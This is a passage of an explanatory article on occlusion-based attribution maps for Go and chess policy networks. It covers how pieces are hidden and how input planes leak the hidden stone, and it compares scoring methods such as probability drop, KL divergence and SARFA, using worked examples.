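# Occlusion analysis of game-playing networks: finding which board positions drive a predicted move

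## What does a move-prediction network take in and give out?

Occlusion analysis is a method for finding which parts of an input a neural network relies on. An analyst hides or removes one part, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. In board games, the input is a position in Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess), and the output is usually a prediction of the next move. The hidden part is usually a stone, a piece or a small region. Repeating the test across the board gives an attribution map, or saliency map, which is a picture of the board with a number on each point or piece showing how important it is to the output.

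The network under study is a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. Together, these probabilities are the position's move distribution. Well-known programs that use a policy network include AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself; KataGo, an open-source Go program; and Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero.

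### The games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the empty points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. An empty point directly next to a stone is a liberty of that stone, and touching stones of the same colour form a group that shares its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board.

A ladder is a chase that follows from this rule. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender adds a stone to get two, and the attacker reduces it to one again. This repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured. If the defender already has a stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, the group can connect to it and escape. The ladder breaker may be a dozen points from where the chase begins, so ladders are a natural test of whether a network uses distant stones.

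Chess players name the 64 squares by file, a to h from White's left, and by rank, 1 to 8 from White's side. A piece is pinned when moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it to attack. Mate, or checkmate, is an attack on the king that no legal move can stop, and it ends the game.

A chess position examined in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) can show the whole path from board to prediction. White can checkmate in one move by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3. The bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's rook on f7 cannot recapture because Black's knight on g7 blocks it. White also has a pawn on f6 that could capture the knight, and a pawn on g2 with no apparent part in the mate.

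### From board to input planes

A program has to turn a position into numbers before a network can process it. The usual format is a stack of input planes, which are board-sized grids of numbers. For example, one plane might have a 1 wherever there is a black stone and a 0 everywhere else.

AlphaZero's input planes contain little beyond what the rules of each game require. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the planes for chess. Twelve show the pieces: six for the mover's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and six for the opponent's. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these fourteen planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it. Seven further planes appear only once, each with the same number on every square.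 They give the side to move, four castling rights, the move count and the number of moves without progress. *UniMaia* (2026) describes Leela's format, which differs slightly.

| Network | Planes for each position | Positions | Planes that appear once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | 2 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 14 | 8 | 7 | 119 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 45 | 8 | 2 | 362 |
| Leela, chess | 13 | 8 | 8 | 112 |

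White's pawns start on the second rank and never move backwards, so a white pawn on g2 has been there since the game began. With a full history, it appears as a 1 in eight planes, and an analyst who erases it only from the current position leaves seven copies in the input. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, also point out that a network with history planes may give different predictions for the same board depending on how the game got there, even though the current position contains everything a player needs to choose a move.

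KataGo's input includes more hand-coded knowledge. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists 18 planes, plus ten separate numbers for information such as the rules in force and recent passes. Two planes show the stones of each side, and three mark stones with one, two or three liberties. Another three mark stones that a ladder could capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago, and one marks the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Ordinary program code computes these features before the network runs. Wu found that without the game-specific planes and two small adjustments to endgame play, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength.

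These extra planes make it harder to study which inputs the network relies on. A ladder breaker enters KataGo's input both as a stone and through its effect on the ladder planes. If an analyst erases the stone but leaves the ladder planes unchanged, the network still receives the information that the ladder fails, and its output may hardly change. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) makes the general point that input planes depend on one another, since liberties follow from stones and each past position is nearly the same as the next.

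AlphaZero and Leela also turn the board to face the player to move, so the first six piece planes always hold that player's pieces. An occlusion map for a position with Black to move therefore has to be turned back to the usual orientation before it is read.

### From planes to move probabilities

The planes pass through many layers of arithmetic and come out as one raw score, or logit, for every move the format can express. In Go that means 361 points and a pass. AlphaZero's chess version has 4,672 slots, which come from 64 starting squares and 73 ways of leaving each. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position, so the program masks them out and turns the remaining logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

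$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b \in L(s)} e^{z_b}}$$

Here $s$ is the position, $z_a$ is the logit of move $a$, and $L(s)$ is the set of legal moves. AlphaZero sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest, which gives the same result.

For the mating position, Lin and colleagues report logits of 2.26 for pawn takes g7, 2.04 for queen takes h7 and 1.95 for queen takes d7. Raising $e$ to those powers gives 9.58, 7.69 and 7.03. The other legal moves add about 2.5 in total, which brings the sum to about 26.8. Dividing each value by that sum gives probabilities of 35.8%, 28.8% and 26.1%, up to rounding, so the most probable move is pawn takes g7, which is not the mate.

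The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. Because the probabilities must sum to one, removing a piece can raise a move's probability without changing that move's logit, by lowering the logits of other moves. Removing a piece can also change the set of legal moves $L(s)$, by opening a line for another piece or by eliminating the moves that the missing piece could have made.

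The layers in between have changed since 2017. AlphaZero used convolutions, which at each step combine the numbers on a square with those on its neighbours. Information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) attributes earlier networks' trouble with distant pieces to this limitation. Strong open chess networks are now transformers, the architecture behind language models, and they treat the 64 squares as tokens, as a language model treats pieces of text. Information can pass between any two squares in a single layer. The Leela team reports that its transformer BT4 is nearly 300 Elo stronger than its strongest convolutional network when both choose moves from the policy alone, without search. (Elo is the chess rating scale; a lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%.) *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and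 colleagues, 2026) describes the current design and reports that it adds more than 100 Elo to the full engine's strength.

BT4, the network in the mating example, has 15 layers and about 191 million parameters, and each of its 64 tokens starts as a list of 112 numbers, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). These numbers are the values of Leela's 112 planes at one square, so an analyst can hide a piece in the same way as before. For its output, BT4 computes a logit for every pair of starting and destination squares, a 64 by 64 table, and then keeps the legal moves. The internal values also correspond to squares, so analysts can test them as well as the input. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used this correspondence in 2024 to trace which squares' internal values a Leela network needed for its chosen move.

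### Policy, value and the engine's move

Most of these networks have a second output, the value, which estimates how the game will end from a position. AlphaZero gives it as one number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, while Leela gives probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A Q-value estimates the result of playing one particular move in a position. A network with only policy and value outputs doesn't give Q-values directly, but an analyst can get one by making the move on the board, running the network on the new position and reading the value from the perspective of the player who moved.

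A full engine then adds search. As Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, explains, a chess program has to evaluate positions and also to search through moves and replies, because no search reaches the end of most games. AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search, which follows one line of play after another from the current position. At each step KataGo takes the move with the highest

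$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability, $N(a)$ counts the visits to that move, and $c$ is a constant (1.1 in KataGo). The policy dominates at first. As visits pile up the second term shrinks and the values take over. In match play AlphaZero finally chooses the move with the most visits.

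One might want to explain the move distribution, the value, or the move the engine plays after search. An explanation of one may not hold for another. The move distribution, or policy, shares most of its layers with the value, but the policy is trained on the share of visits each move received in a search, and the value on the result of the game. An extra pawn far from the fighting may raise White's winning chances considerably without changing the best move.

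The mating position shows how much search can depart from the policy. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of chess to score any line that ends the game, so it needs only one visit to queen takes h7 to record a certain win, however the g2 pawn affected the policy network's prediction. A map of what lowered the mate's probability would describe the policy fairly but explain very little about the engine's move.

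Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured such gaps in another Leela transformer. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles whose solution ranked first in a prediction read from a middle layer but not in the final output. In 97.0% of these "forgotten" puzzles, the network's value was better after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. When they ran the search that generates Leela's training data, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. They picked these puzzles because the policy fails on them, so the percentages don't show how often policy and value disagree in ordinary games. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) gives a broader hint. It reports that choosing moves by value typically scores about 150 Elo higher on puzzles than choosing by policy, though this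 result is also limited to puzzles.

Much interpretability work deliberately leaves out search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies the network alone to understand the "intuitive" side of its play, not to find the truth about the position. Occlusion of a policy network also examines the network without search.

### Relying on a piece

A network relied on a stone if a particular output would have been different with something else in the stone's place. Whether the stone matters in the game is a separate question about Go, which a strong player or a deep search can settle without looking at the network. A map is faithful if it shows what the network used, whether or not people find it sensible. McGrath and colleagues make much the same distinction between explanations that reflect a model's computation and rationalisations of it.

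White can mate on h7 with or without the pawn on g2, but the pawn strongly affects the network's prediction. When Lin and colleagues removed it, the probability the network gave to the mating move rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. The probability rose almost as much, to 90.6%, when they left the pawn on the board and switched off an internal feature that detects the mover's own pawn on g2. This suggests that the change wasn't just an accident of altering the board. This is only one position, and their explanation, that the network gives too much weight to defence, is an interpretation. Still, a faithful map for this move has to mark the g2 pawn strongly, even though a chess teacher would probably call that map wrong.

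A stone can also matter in the game without affecting the network's prediction. In Go, a ladder breaker may decide a fight, but a network that evaluates the ladder incorrectly gives the same move probabilities with or without it. A faithful map leaves that stone blank. Judging maps by whether they highlight the stones experts pick would penalize this map, even though it correctly shows that the stone didn't affect the prediction.

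It also matters whether a claim is about a move's logit or its probability. Removing the g2 pawn raised the mate's logit from 2.04 to 3.59, but it lowered the logit of pawn takes g7 from 2.26 to −2.29 and that of queen takes d7 from 1.95 to −1.42. If the mate's logit had stayed the same while the other logits changed as they did, the mate's probability would still have reached about 70%. Most of the pawn's effect on that probability therefore came from changes in the logits of competing moves.

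Instead of emptying g2, an analyst could have put, for example, a black pawn or a white knight there. Either would make a different comparison and might give a different answer.

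## How is an occlusion map of a board made?

The method comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether a network that labels photographs locates the object itself or relies on the scene around it. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network and recorded the probability of the correct label. They repeated this until the square had covered every part of the picture, then plotted the probabilities by the square's position to make a heat map.

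One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network therefore doesn't show that the output depends on whatever caused the response.

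*Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go* (Pang and Ito, 2018) applies occlusion to Go by covering portions of the board. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) applies it to chess and Go by removing single pieces.

### The procedure

For a policy network, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the output under study, such as the probability of its top move.
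2. Choose a region of the board.
3. Put the replacement in that region, and update any other input planes that depend on it.
4. Run the network on the altered input.
5. Subtract the new output from the original one and store the difference for that region.
6. Restore the original position and return to step 2 with the next region, until the regions have covered the board.
7. Draw the board and colour each point or piece by its stored number.

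If $f(x)$ is the output for the original input $x$, and $x_r$ is the same input with region $r$ replaced, the stored number is

$$d(r) = f(x) - f(x_r)$$

A positive number means the output fell when the region was hidden, so the region had supported it. A negative number means the region had lowered the output. In the previous section's chess position, the g2 pawn's number for the mating move is −62.9 percentage points. Here $f$ is one move's probability, but it could also be a logit, or step 5 could compare whole move distributions.

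Some maps, such as those by Zeiler and Fergus, leave out the subtraction and plot the probability itself. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) warns that the colour at a region on such a map shows the result with that region hidden. Important regions therefore have low values on these maps but high values on maps of differences, so a reader has to know which kind of map it is.

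The colour scale can mislead too. Mandai and Kaneko (2018), in *Visualization of Neural Network Inference in the Game of Go*, scaled their gradient-based saliency maps to run from 0 to 1 before colouring them, and analysts can scale occlusion maps the same way. After scaling, a map whose largest change is half a percentage point looks as vivid as one whose largest change is fifty points. Printing the original numbers beside the colours avoids this.

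Removing a piece can change which moves are legal, so Puri and colleagues compare only the moves that are legal in both positions. This comparison cannot score the piece that makes the move under study, because removing that piece also removes the move. Counting the missing move as having zero probability would give the moving piece the largest possible drop in every position, whatever the network had learned.

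### Choosing the region

The smallest region that can be hidden on a board is a single point or piece, and in Go one stone can decide a fight. Image researchers usually hide many pixels at once, since one pixel rarely matters to a photograph. Fong and Vedaldi, for example, used squares 35 pixels wide and moved them 28 pixels at a time, according to the supplement to their *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes* (2017).

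Removing one piece at a time gives the sharpest map, and each score belongs to a specific piece. Puri and colleagues did this in both games, but skipped any removal that would leave an illegal position, such as removing a king in chess. Applied strictly, the rule also excludes some pinned pieces. Suppose it is White's turn and a black knight stands between a white rook and the black king. Removing the knight would leave Black in check with White to move, which is illegal. The knight therefore gets no score, even if it is the reason for White's move. A blank square can mean "no effect" or "not tested", and the map should distinguish the two.

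Removing a stone in Go does not cause this problem, because it never leaves a group without liberties. The emptied point becomes a liberty for every stone next to it, and groups elsewhere keep their liberties.

A connected group is another natural region to remove in Go. It resembles a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels that some image researchers hide instead of a square. Removing one stone from the middle of a group may split the group in two and give both halves a new liberty, whereas removing the whole group leaves no fragments. But the map then has only one number for the group and can't show which stones mattered. Large groups also tend to get large numbers because more of the board has changed. Dividing by the number of stones would correct for size, but it assumes that each stone contributed equally.

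A 3 by 3 window hides everything inside it, which may include stones of both colours and empty points. It can show the effect of a local shape as a whole, while single removals would test each stone separately. However, if one hidden stone raised the move's probability and another lowered it, the two effects may cancel.

Neighbouring windows overlap, so the analyst has to decide how to turn their numbers into a map. One option is to store each number at the window's centre, much as Zeiler and Fergus plotted theirs by the position of the grey square. Another is to give each point the average over all the windows that covered it:

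$$m(q) = \frac{1}{n(q)} \sum_{w \,\ni\, q} d(w)$$

Here $q$ is a point, the sum runs over the windows $w$ that contain it, and $n(q)$ is the number of those windows.

Averaging spreads a stone's importance over its neighbours. Suppose that only one stone on the board matters, that hiding it always lowers the output by 90 percentage points, and that it stands well away from the edge. Nine windows cover the stone, and all nine give 90, so its average is 90. Nine windows also cover the point directly beside it, but only six of them include the stone, so that point averages 60. The rest of the pattern follows by the same counting:

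| Position relative to the stone | Windows that also hide the stone | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The stone itself | 9 of 9 | 90 |
| Directly beside it | 6 of 9 | 60 |
| Diagonally beside it | 4 of 9 | 40 |
| Two points away in a straight line | 3 of 9 | 30 |
| Two points along and one across | 2 of 9 | 20 |
| Two points along and two across | 1 of 9 | 10 |

One stone thus colours a 5 by 5 area. This looks the same on the map as a real dependence on several neighbouring stones, but mapping the effect of removing each stone on its own would distinguish the two.

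The distortion is worse in a corner if the windows have to stay inside the board. If the same stone is on the 3-3 point, the third line from both edges, every window that covers any of the nine points nearest the corner also hides the stone. All nine points therefore average the full 90, and the map marks them as equally important even though only the stone matters.

### Choosing the replacement

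Image researchers have tried several alternatives to the grey square. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a version by Zhou and colleagues that fills the patch with random pixels. Fong and Vedaldi used the average pixel value, and also a circular patch that blurred the picture underneath. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, calls the exact choice of mask arbitrary. Grey isn't reliably neutral either. In a demonstration from MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, a network labelled a photograph "notebook" after a grey square covered part of it.

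Puri and colleagues say a replacement should remove information without adding any. This is harder on a board than in a photograph because every value a point can normally take already means something in the game. In Go, a point holds a black stone, a white stone or nothing, and an empty point may give a group a liberty. In chess, an empty square may let a rook through. The usual encoding has no value for "unknown". Blurring doesn't help, since it would put fractions such as 0.3 of a stone into planes that otherwise hold only 0 and 1.

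Zero is the simplest replacement to code, but its meaning depends on the planes. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, describe the encoding of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. A 0 in one of the current player's stone planes can mean that the point is empty, that it holds an opponent's stone, or that the plane refers to a time before the game began. If both players' current planes have a 0 at a point, the point is empty, so setting both to 0 there removes the stone.

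Setting an empty point to zero can't show whether it matters in such an encoding, because the planes already hold zeros there. The input doesn't change, so the score is exactly zero even if the network's move depends on that point being empty. Puri and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method and suggest adding pieces to empty squares as a future remedy.

Other encodings mark empty points explicitly. The first AlphaGo, from 2016, had separate planes for the player's stones, the opponent's stones and empty points, and another plane filled with 1s. Setting every plane to zero at one point makes that point neither occupied nor empty, which never happens on a real board. The most similar normal input is the border of zeros that a convolutional network adds around the board so that its filters can work at the edge. The network may therefore process the zeroed point as if it were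 off the board, and a large change in the output could be due to that and have little to do with the removed stone.

Planes that describe the whole position cause a subtler problem. The network that Mandai and Kaneko trained has sixteen stone planes and one plane for the side to move, which is all 1s for Black and all 0s for White. If an analyst writes zeros into all seventeen planes at one point, the result is an ordinary empty point when White is to move. When Black is to move, the last plane contradicts itself, with a 0 at that point and 1s everywhere else. The same code therefore performs a different test depending on whose turn it is. In chess, it could produce a plane that marks White's right to castle on 63 squares but not on the 64th. Leaving such planes unchanged is safer. Hammersborg and Strümke did this when they trained an additional network to hide parts of chess positions, which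 could hide values only in the twelve piece planes.

**A legal empty point.** The analyst can instead take the stone off the board and have the program's own code rebuild all the planes, so that liberty counts, ladder planes and markers for empty points agree with the new position. This tests how the network's output would change if the stone were absent. However, the altered board is a different position, which may have a different best move and may be unlike anything the network trained on.

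Replacing a black stone with a white one changes the position more than removing it, because one side loses a stone and the other gains one. A large difference in the network's output might come from either the loss or the gain. The swap can also create an illegal position. For example, if the black stone had black neighbours on all four sides, the white stone that replaces it has no liberties.

Swapping one piece for another is more useful in chess, because it can separate a piece's different effects. In the mating position, removing Black's knight from g7 opens the rook's line to h7 and also takes away the knight's moves. A black pawn on g7 would still block the rook but wouldn't move like a knight. If removing the knight changed the output much more than replacing it with a pawn did, that would suggest the knight matters mainly because it blocks the rook.

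### When a removed stone leaves traces

Input planes other than KataGo's ladder planes can also reveal a hidden stone. The first AlphaGo's encoding marked each stone with a 1 in a colour plane, in one of eight planes for its group's liberties, and in one of eight planes for how long ago it was played. Deleting the stone only from its colour plane leaves the other two 1s, which still show that the point is occupied. It also leaves the liberty counts of neighbouring groups unchanged, although the newly empty point should raise them.

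These leaks can make an important stone look unimportant. They can also make an unimportant stone look important, since contradictory planes may disturb the output more than a clean removal would. Leaks in the planes for the current position can be found by encoding the altered board from scratch and comparing the result with the edited planes. Any number that differs is a leak or an error.

History planes are harder to correct. If the analyst deletes a stone only from the current position, the stone is still present in the previous one, so the change looks like a capture. Mandai and Kaneko avoided this by deleting the stone from all eight positions in the history.

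Even this leaves a trace if a player placed the stone within the last seven moves. The history then contains a turn on which no new stone appears, as if the player had passed. If the stone captured others, they disappear from the history without a visible cause. No single correction fixes every case, because the altered position may not follow from any sensible sequence of moves.

Stones in Go stay where they are, so deleting one point from all eight positions in the history usually works. Chess pieces move, so the analyst has to trace a piece back and delete it from the square it occupied in each position. A knight now on f3 may have stood on g1 three positions earlier, and clearing f3 throughout the history would leave the older copy on g1. If the knight captured a bishop when it arrived, clearing f3 would also delete the bishop from earlier positions.

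Another option is to discard the history, either by filling the earlier planes with zeros or by copying the altered position into all of them. Zeros normally mean that the game hadn't started, which doesn't fit a position with a hundred stones. Copies imply that nothing has moved for several turns. The original position needs the same treatment before the comparison. Otherwise, the stored difference mixes the effect of the missing piece with that of the missing history.

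### One corner, two maps

An invented example shows how much the replacement matters. In the corner below, Black is to move and can capture the white stone on b2 by playing at its last liberty, b1, marked x.

```
4   .   .   .   .
3   .   B   W   .
2   B   W   B   .
1   .   x   .   .
    a   b   c   d
```

The invented network has planes for black stones, white stones, and stones with one liberty. It chooses between b1 and one move elsewhere on the board. The move elsewhere always has a logit of 2. The logit of b1 starts at 0, gains 1 if the white plane has a 1 at b2, and gains 3 if the one-liberty plane has a 1 at b2. In the original position, the logit is therefore 4, and the softmax gives b1 a probability of

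$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2} = 88.1\%$$

We first delete each stone from its colour plane only. Deleting the white stone on b2 lowers the logit by 1, to 3, but its mark stays in the one-liberty plane. The probability falls by 15 percentage points, to 73.1%. Deleting any of the three black stones changes nothing, because this network doesn't use the black plane. Deleting the white stone on c3 also changes nothing.

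Next, we remove the stones one at a time and recompute the liberties. Without the white stone on b2, both contributions disappear, the logit is 0 and the probability is 11.9%. Without the black stone on a2, the white stone has a second liberty, so its mark in the one-liberty plane disappears. The logit falls to 1 and the probability to 26.9%. Removing the stone on b3 or c2 has the same effect. Removing the stone on c3 still has no effect, because it doesn't touch b2.

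The two maps, in percentage points and rounded, look like this:

```
    Colour plane only         Legal empty point

4    .    .    .    .          .    .    .    .
3    .    0    0    .          .   61    0    .
2    0   15    0    .         61   76   61    .
1    .    .    .    .          .    .    .    .
     a    b    c    d          a    b    c    d
```

Both maps describe the same network correctly. The left map shows which entries in the colour planes affect the output when everything else stays fixed, while the right map shows which stones the output depends on by any route, including the liberty count. Someone who mistook the left map for the right one would conclude that the network ignores the black stones around b2, even though each of them is necessary for its high probability of capturing.

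For a network whose only inputs are the current stones, the two replacements would be identical. The two maps can differ more as the input includes more information beyond the current stones. A published map is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which input planes changed.

### How many runs a map takes

Occlusion needs one run of the network for each region, plus one for the original position. Fleuret says in *Visualizing the processing in the input* that this takes a lot of computation for photographs, where ideally there would be one run per pixel. Zeiler and Fergus's network took images of 224 by 224 pixels, so this would mean 50,176 runs. Moving the covered region in larger steps reduces the number, but Bau still counts hundreds of runs for one image.

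Boards are much smaller:

| Regions | Altered positions |
|---|---|
| Single points on a 19 by 19 Go board | 361 |
| 3 by 3 windows kept inside that board | 17 × 17 = 289 |
| Pieces other than kings in chess | at most 30 |

The Go figure is an upper limit for removals, since the analyst can skip empty points. A position with 120 stones needs 120 runs. The altered positions are independent, so the network can process many in one batch.

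Testing more replacements at each position on the board takes more runs of the network. Replacing each of 30 chess pieces with every other piece of either colour except a king takes up to 270 runs. Testing the 241 empty points in the Go position with a black stone and then a white one takes up to 482.

Explaining the move of a full engine multiplies the computation, because every altered position needs its own search. In test games on a 9 by 9 board, Mandai and Kaneko's program made 400 search steps for each move. At that rate, a map of all 81 points would take about 32,400 evaluations by the network. When they studied the search, Mandai and Kaneko added random noise to the input at the chosen point instead of removing stones, because removing stones would have led the search to explore very different positions.

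## How should a change in the move distribution be scored?

When the network outputs a single number, a hidden piece's score can be the original output minus the new one. But a move distribution may contain forty probabilities in chess and more than three hundred in Go, and there are several reasonable ways to reduce their changes to one number for the map. Different methods can rank the same pieces in different orders.

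In *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, their short guide to the method, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) compare the Q-values in a chess position before and after removing each of three pieces. White is to move, and the engine Stockfish plays the bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. A white knight protects the bishop there. Without the knight, the bishop move loses most of its value. Without White's queen on d1, every move loses about the same amount. Without Black's pawn on c6, the bishop move keeps its value, but a different bishop move, to b4, becomes better. They argue that a map explaining the move to b6 should mark the knight and leave out the queen and the pawn.

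An invented position with three legal moves, A, B and C, illustrates the same pattern numerically. Removing piece X lowers all three Q-values equally, as with the queen. Removing Y raises the Q-value of an alternative move, as with the pawn, and removing Z lowers only the chosen move's Q-value, as with the knight.

| Position | Q-values of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
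| Without X | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| Without Y | 2, 3, 0 | 25.9%, 70.5%, 3.5% |
| Without Z | 0, 1, 0 | 21.2%, 57.6%, 21.2% |

The probabilities are the softmax of the Q-values. For a policy network, the same arithmetic would apply to the logits. The player chooses A in the original position and would choose B if either Y or Z were missing.

### Scores for the chosen move

The simplest score, already used for the g2 pawn, is the fall in the chosen move's probability. With $s$ for the original position, $s'$ for the altered one and $a$ for the chosen move, it is

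$$\Delta p = p(a \mid s) - p(a \mid s')$$

This gives 0 for X, 0.41 for Y and 0.45 for Z. The score is easy to read, but it barely registers changes in probabilities close to 1. Suppose a network gives an obvious recapture 99.9%, and removing a piece lowers that to 99%. The score is only 0.009, so the piece barely shows on the map, even though removing it makes the network ten times as likely to play another move.

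The fall in log-odds does register this change. The log-odds of a move are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other moves together:

$$\ln \frac{p(a \mid s)}{1 - p(a \mid s)} = z_a - \ln \sum_{b \neq a} e^{z_b}$$

In the recapture example, the log-odds fall by 2.3, the same as for a move that drops from 50% to 9%. As the right-hand side shows, the score measures the move's own logit minus the combined strength of its rivals. Log-odds work best for moves to which the network gives a substantial probability, because a drop from 0.1% to 0.01% also lowers them by 2.3, even though the network was never likely to play that move.

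The log-odds of A fall by 1.74 without Y and by 2 without Z. Comparing A with one rival at a time shows that the two pieces work in different ways, a difference that neither this score nor the fall in probability reveals. The log of the ratio between two moves' probabilities is the difference between their logits, $z_a - z_b$, and no other move affects it. Without Y, A's lead over B drops from 1 to −1, but its lead over C stays at 2. Without Z, A's lead over both B and C falls by 2. So Y supports A only against B, while Z supports A against both.

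The same comparison works on a real network. In the mating position from Lin and colleagues, the mate's logit was 0.22 below that of the network's top move, pawn takes g7. After they removed White's pawn from g2, the mate's logit was 5.88 above the capture's. When the question is why the network preferred the capture to the mate, the g2 pawn's score is this shift of 6.1.

### Scores for the whole distribution

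Total variation measures how much probability moved from some moves to others:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2} \sum_b \left| p(b \mid s) - p(b \mid s') \right|$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no move in common. Removing Y shifts 46 percentage points of probability and removing Z shifts 45, so this score ranks Y slightly higher.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the logarithms of the probabilities instead:

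$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_b p(b \mid s) \ln \frac{p(b \mid s)}{p(b \mid s')}$$

The weights in this sum are the original probabilities, so the moves the network first preferred count most. Swapping the two distributions gives most weight to the moves it prefers after the removal. Even with three moves, this changes the order of Y and Z. Y scores 0.45 and Z scores 0.47 with the formula as written, but Y scores 0.47 and Z scores 0.43 with the distributions swapped. A map of "KL divergence" is therefore ambiguous without the direction.

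Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a squared difference. Their agents played Atari video games and had both a policy and a value output. They blurred a small part of the screen and scored the change in the policy as

$$S_\pi = \frac{1}{2} \sum_b (z_b - z'_b)^2$$

where $z_b$ and $z'_b$ are the logits of action $b$ before and after blurring. They chose logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities. When Puri and colleagues restate the formula, they use the policy's probabilities. The two versions can give very different maps. If the Q-values in the invented example are treated as logits, the original formula scores X at 3.38 and both Y and Z at 2. X comes first even though removing it leaves every probability unchanged. The version with probabilities gives 0 for X, 0.19 for Y and 0.17 for Z.

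A policy network may well shift all its logits together when the board changes, because only the differences between them affect its moves. Subtracting each set's average logit before comparing the sets removes this shared shift. X then scores 0, and Y and Z tie at 1.33. With or without this subtraction, squaring also discards the direction of a change and gives a change twice as large four times the weight.

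Experimental evidence supports scoring only the chosen action, rather than all actions together, when the aim is to explain that choice. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced the learned weights of game-playing networks with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and made new maps at each stage. A map that reflects what a network learned should change a lot when those weights are replaced. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues, which score all actions together, changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer affects the agent's choice most directly. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them hardly helped, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more strongly on the output layer.

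Huber and colleagues suggest that a score over all actions mostly reflects a general increase in the output's entropy, meaning that the output is spread more evenly across actions. They tested networks that estimate Q-values for Atari games, so the result may not fully apply to board games.

### Scores for a move's value

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, scored objects on an Atari screen. They painted over one object at a time with the background colour and recorded the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

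$$w = Q(s, a) - Q(s', a)$$

They call an object "good" if this number is positive and "bad" if it is negative.

This score gives 1.5 for X, 0 for Y and 2 for Z. These numbers correctly measure how much each piece contributes to the result expected after A, but they are misleading as an explanation of why the player chooses A. X gets a high score although removing it harms every move equally, and Y gets zero although the player would switch to B without it.

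Greydanus and colleagues also made separate maps for the value output, using half the squared change in the position's value, $\frac{1}{2}(V(s) - V(s'))^2$. If each position in the example is worth as much as its best move, the original position is worth 2, and it is worth 0.5 without X, 3 without Y and 1 without Z. X then scores 1.13, and Y and Z both score 0.5, even though removing Y improves the player's position and removing Z damages it. The unsquared difference would distinguish Y from Z by its sign.

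Policy and value maps often disagreed in their experiments. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a brick wall, the trained agent's policy map marked the ball and the paddle, while its value map marked the part of the wall where the agent was digging a tunnel. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) makes the same distinction. It divides a position's evaluation among its pieces and leaves it to SARFA to explain why a move was chosen.

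### SARFA

Puri and colleagues designed the SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) score to mark the knight in their chess position without marking the queen or the pawn. Specificity means that a piece should score highly only if removing it hurts the chosen move more than other moves, which rules out the queen. Relevance means that a piece should score low if removing it mainly changes the prospects of other moves, which is meant to rule out the pawn.

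The calculation starts by turning the Q-values into probabilities, with $\hat{a}$ as the chosen move:

$$P(s, \hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s, \hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s, a)}} \qquad (1)$$

The fall in this probability, $\Delta p = P(s, \hat{a}) - P(s', \hat{a})$, measures specificity. If all Q-values fall by the same amount, $\Delta p$ is zero.

For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen move and calculates how the remaining probability is divided among the others:

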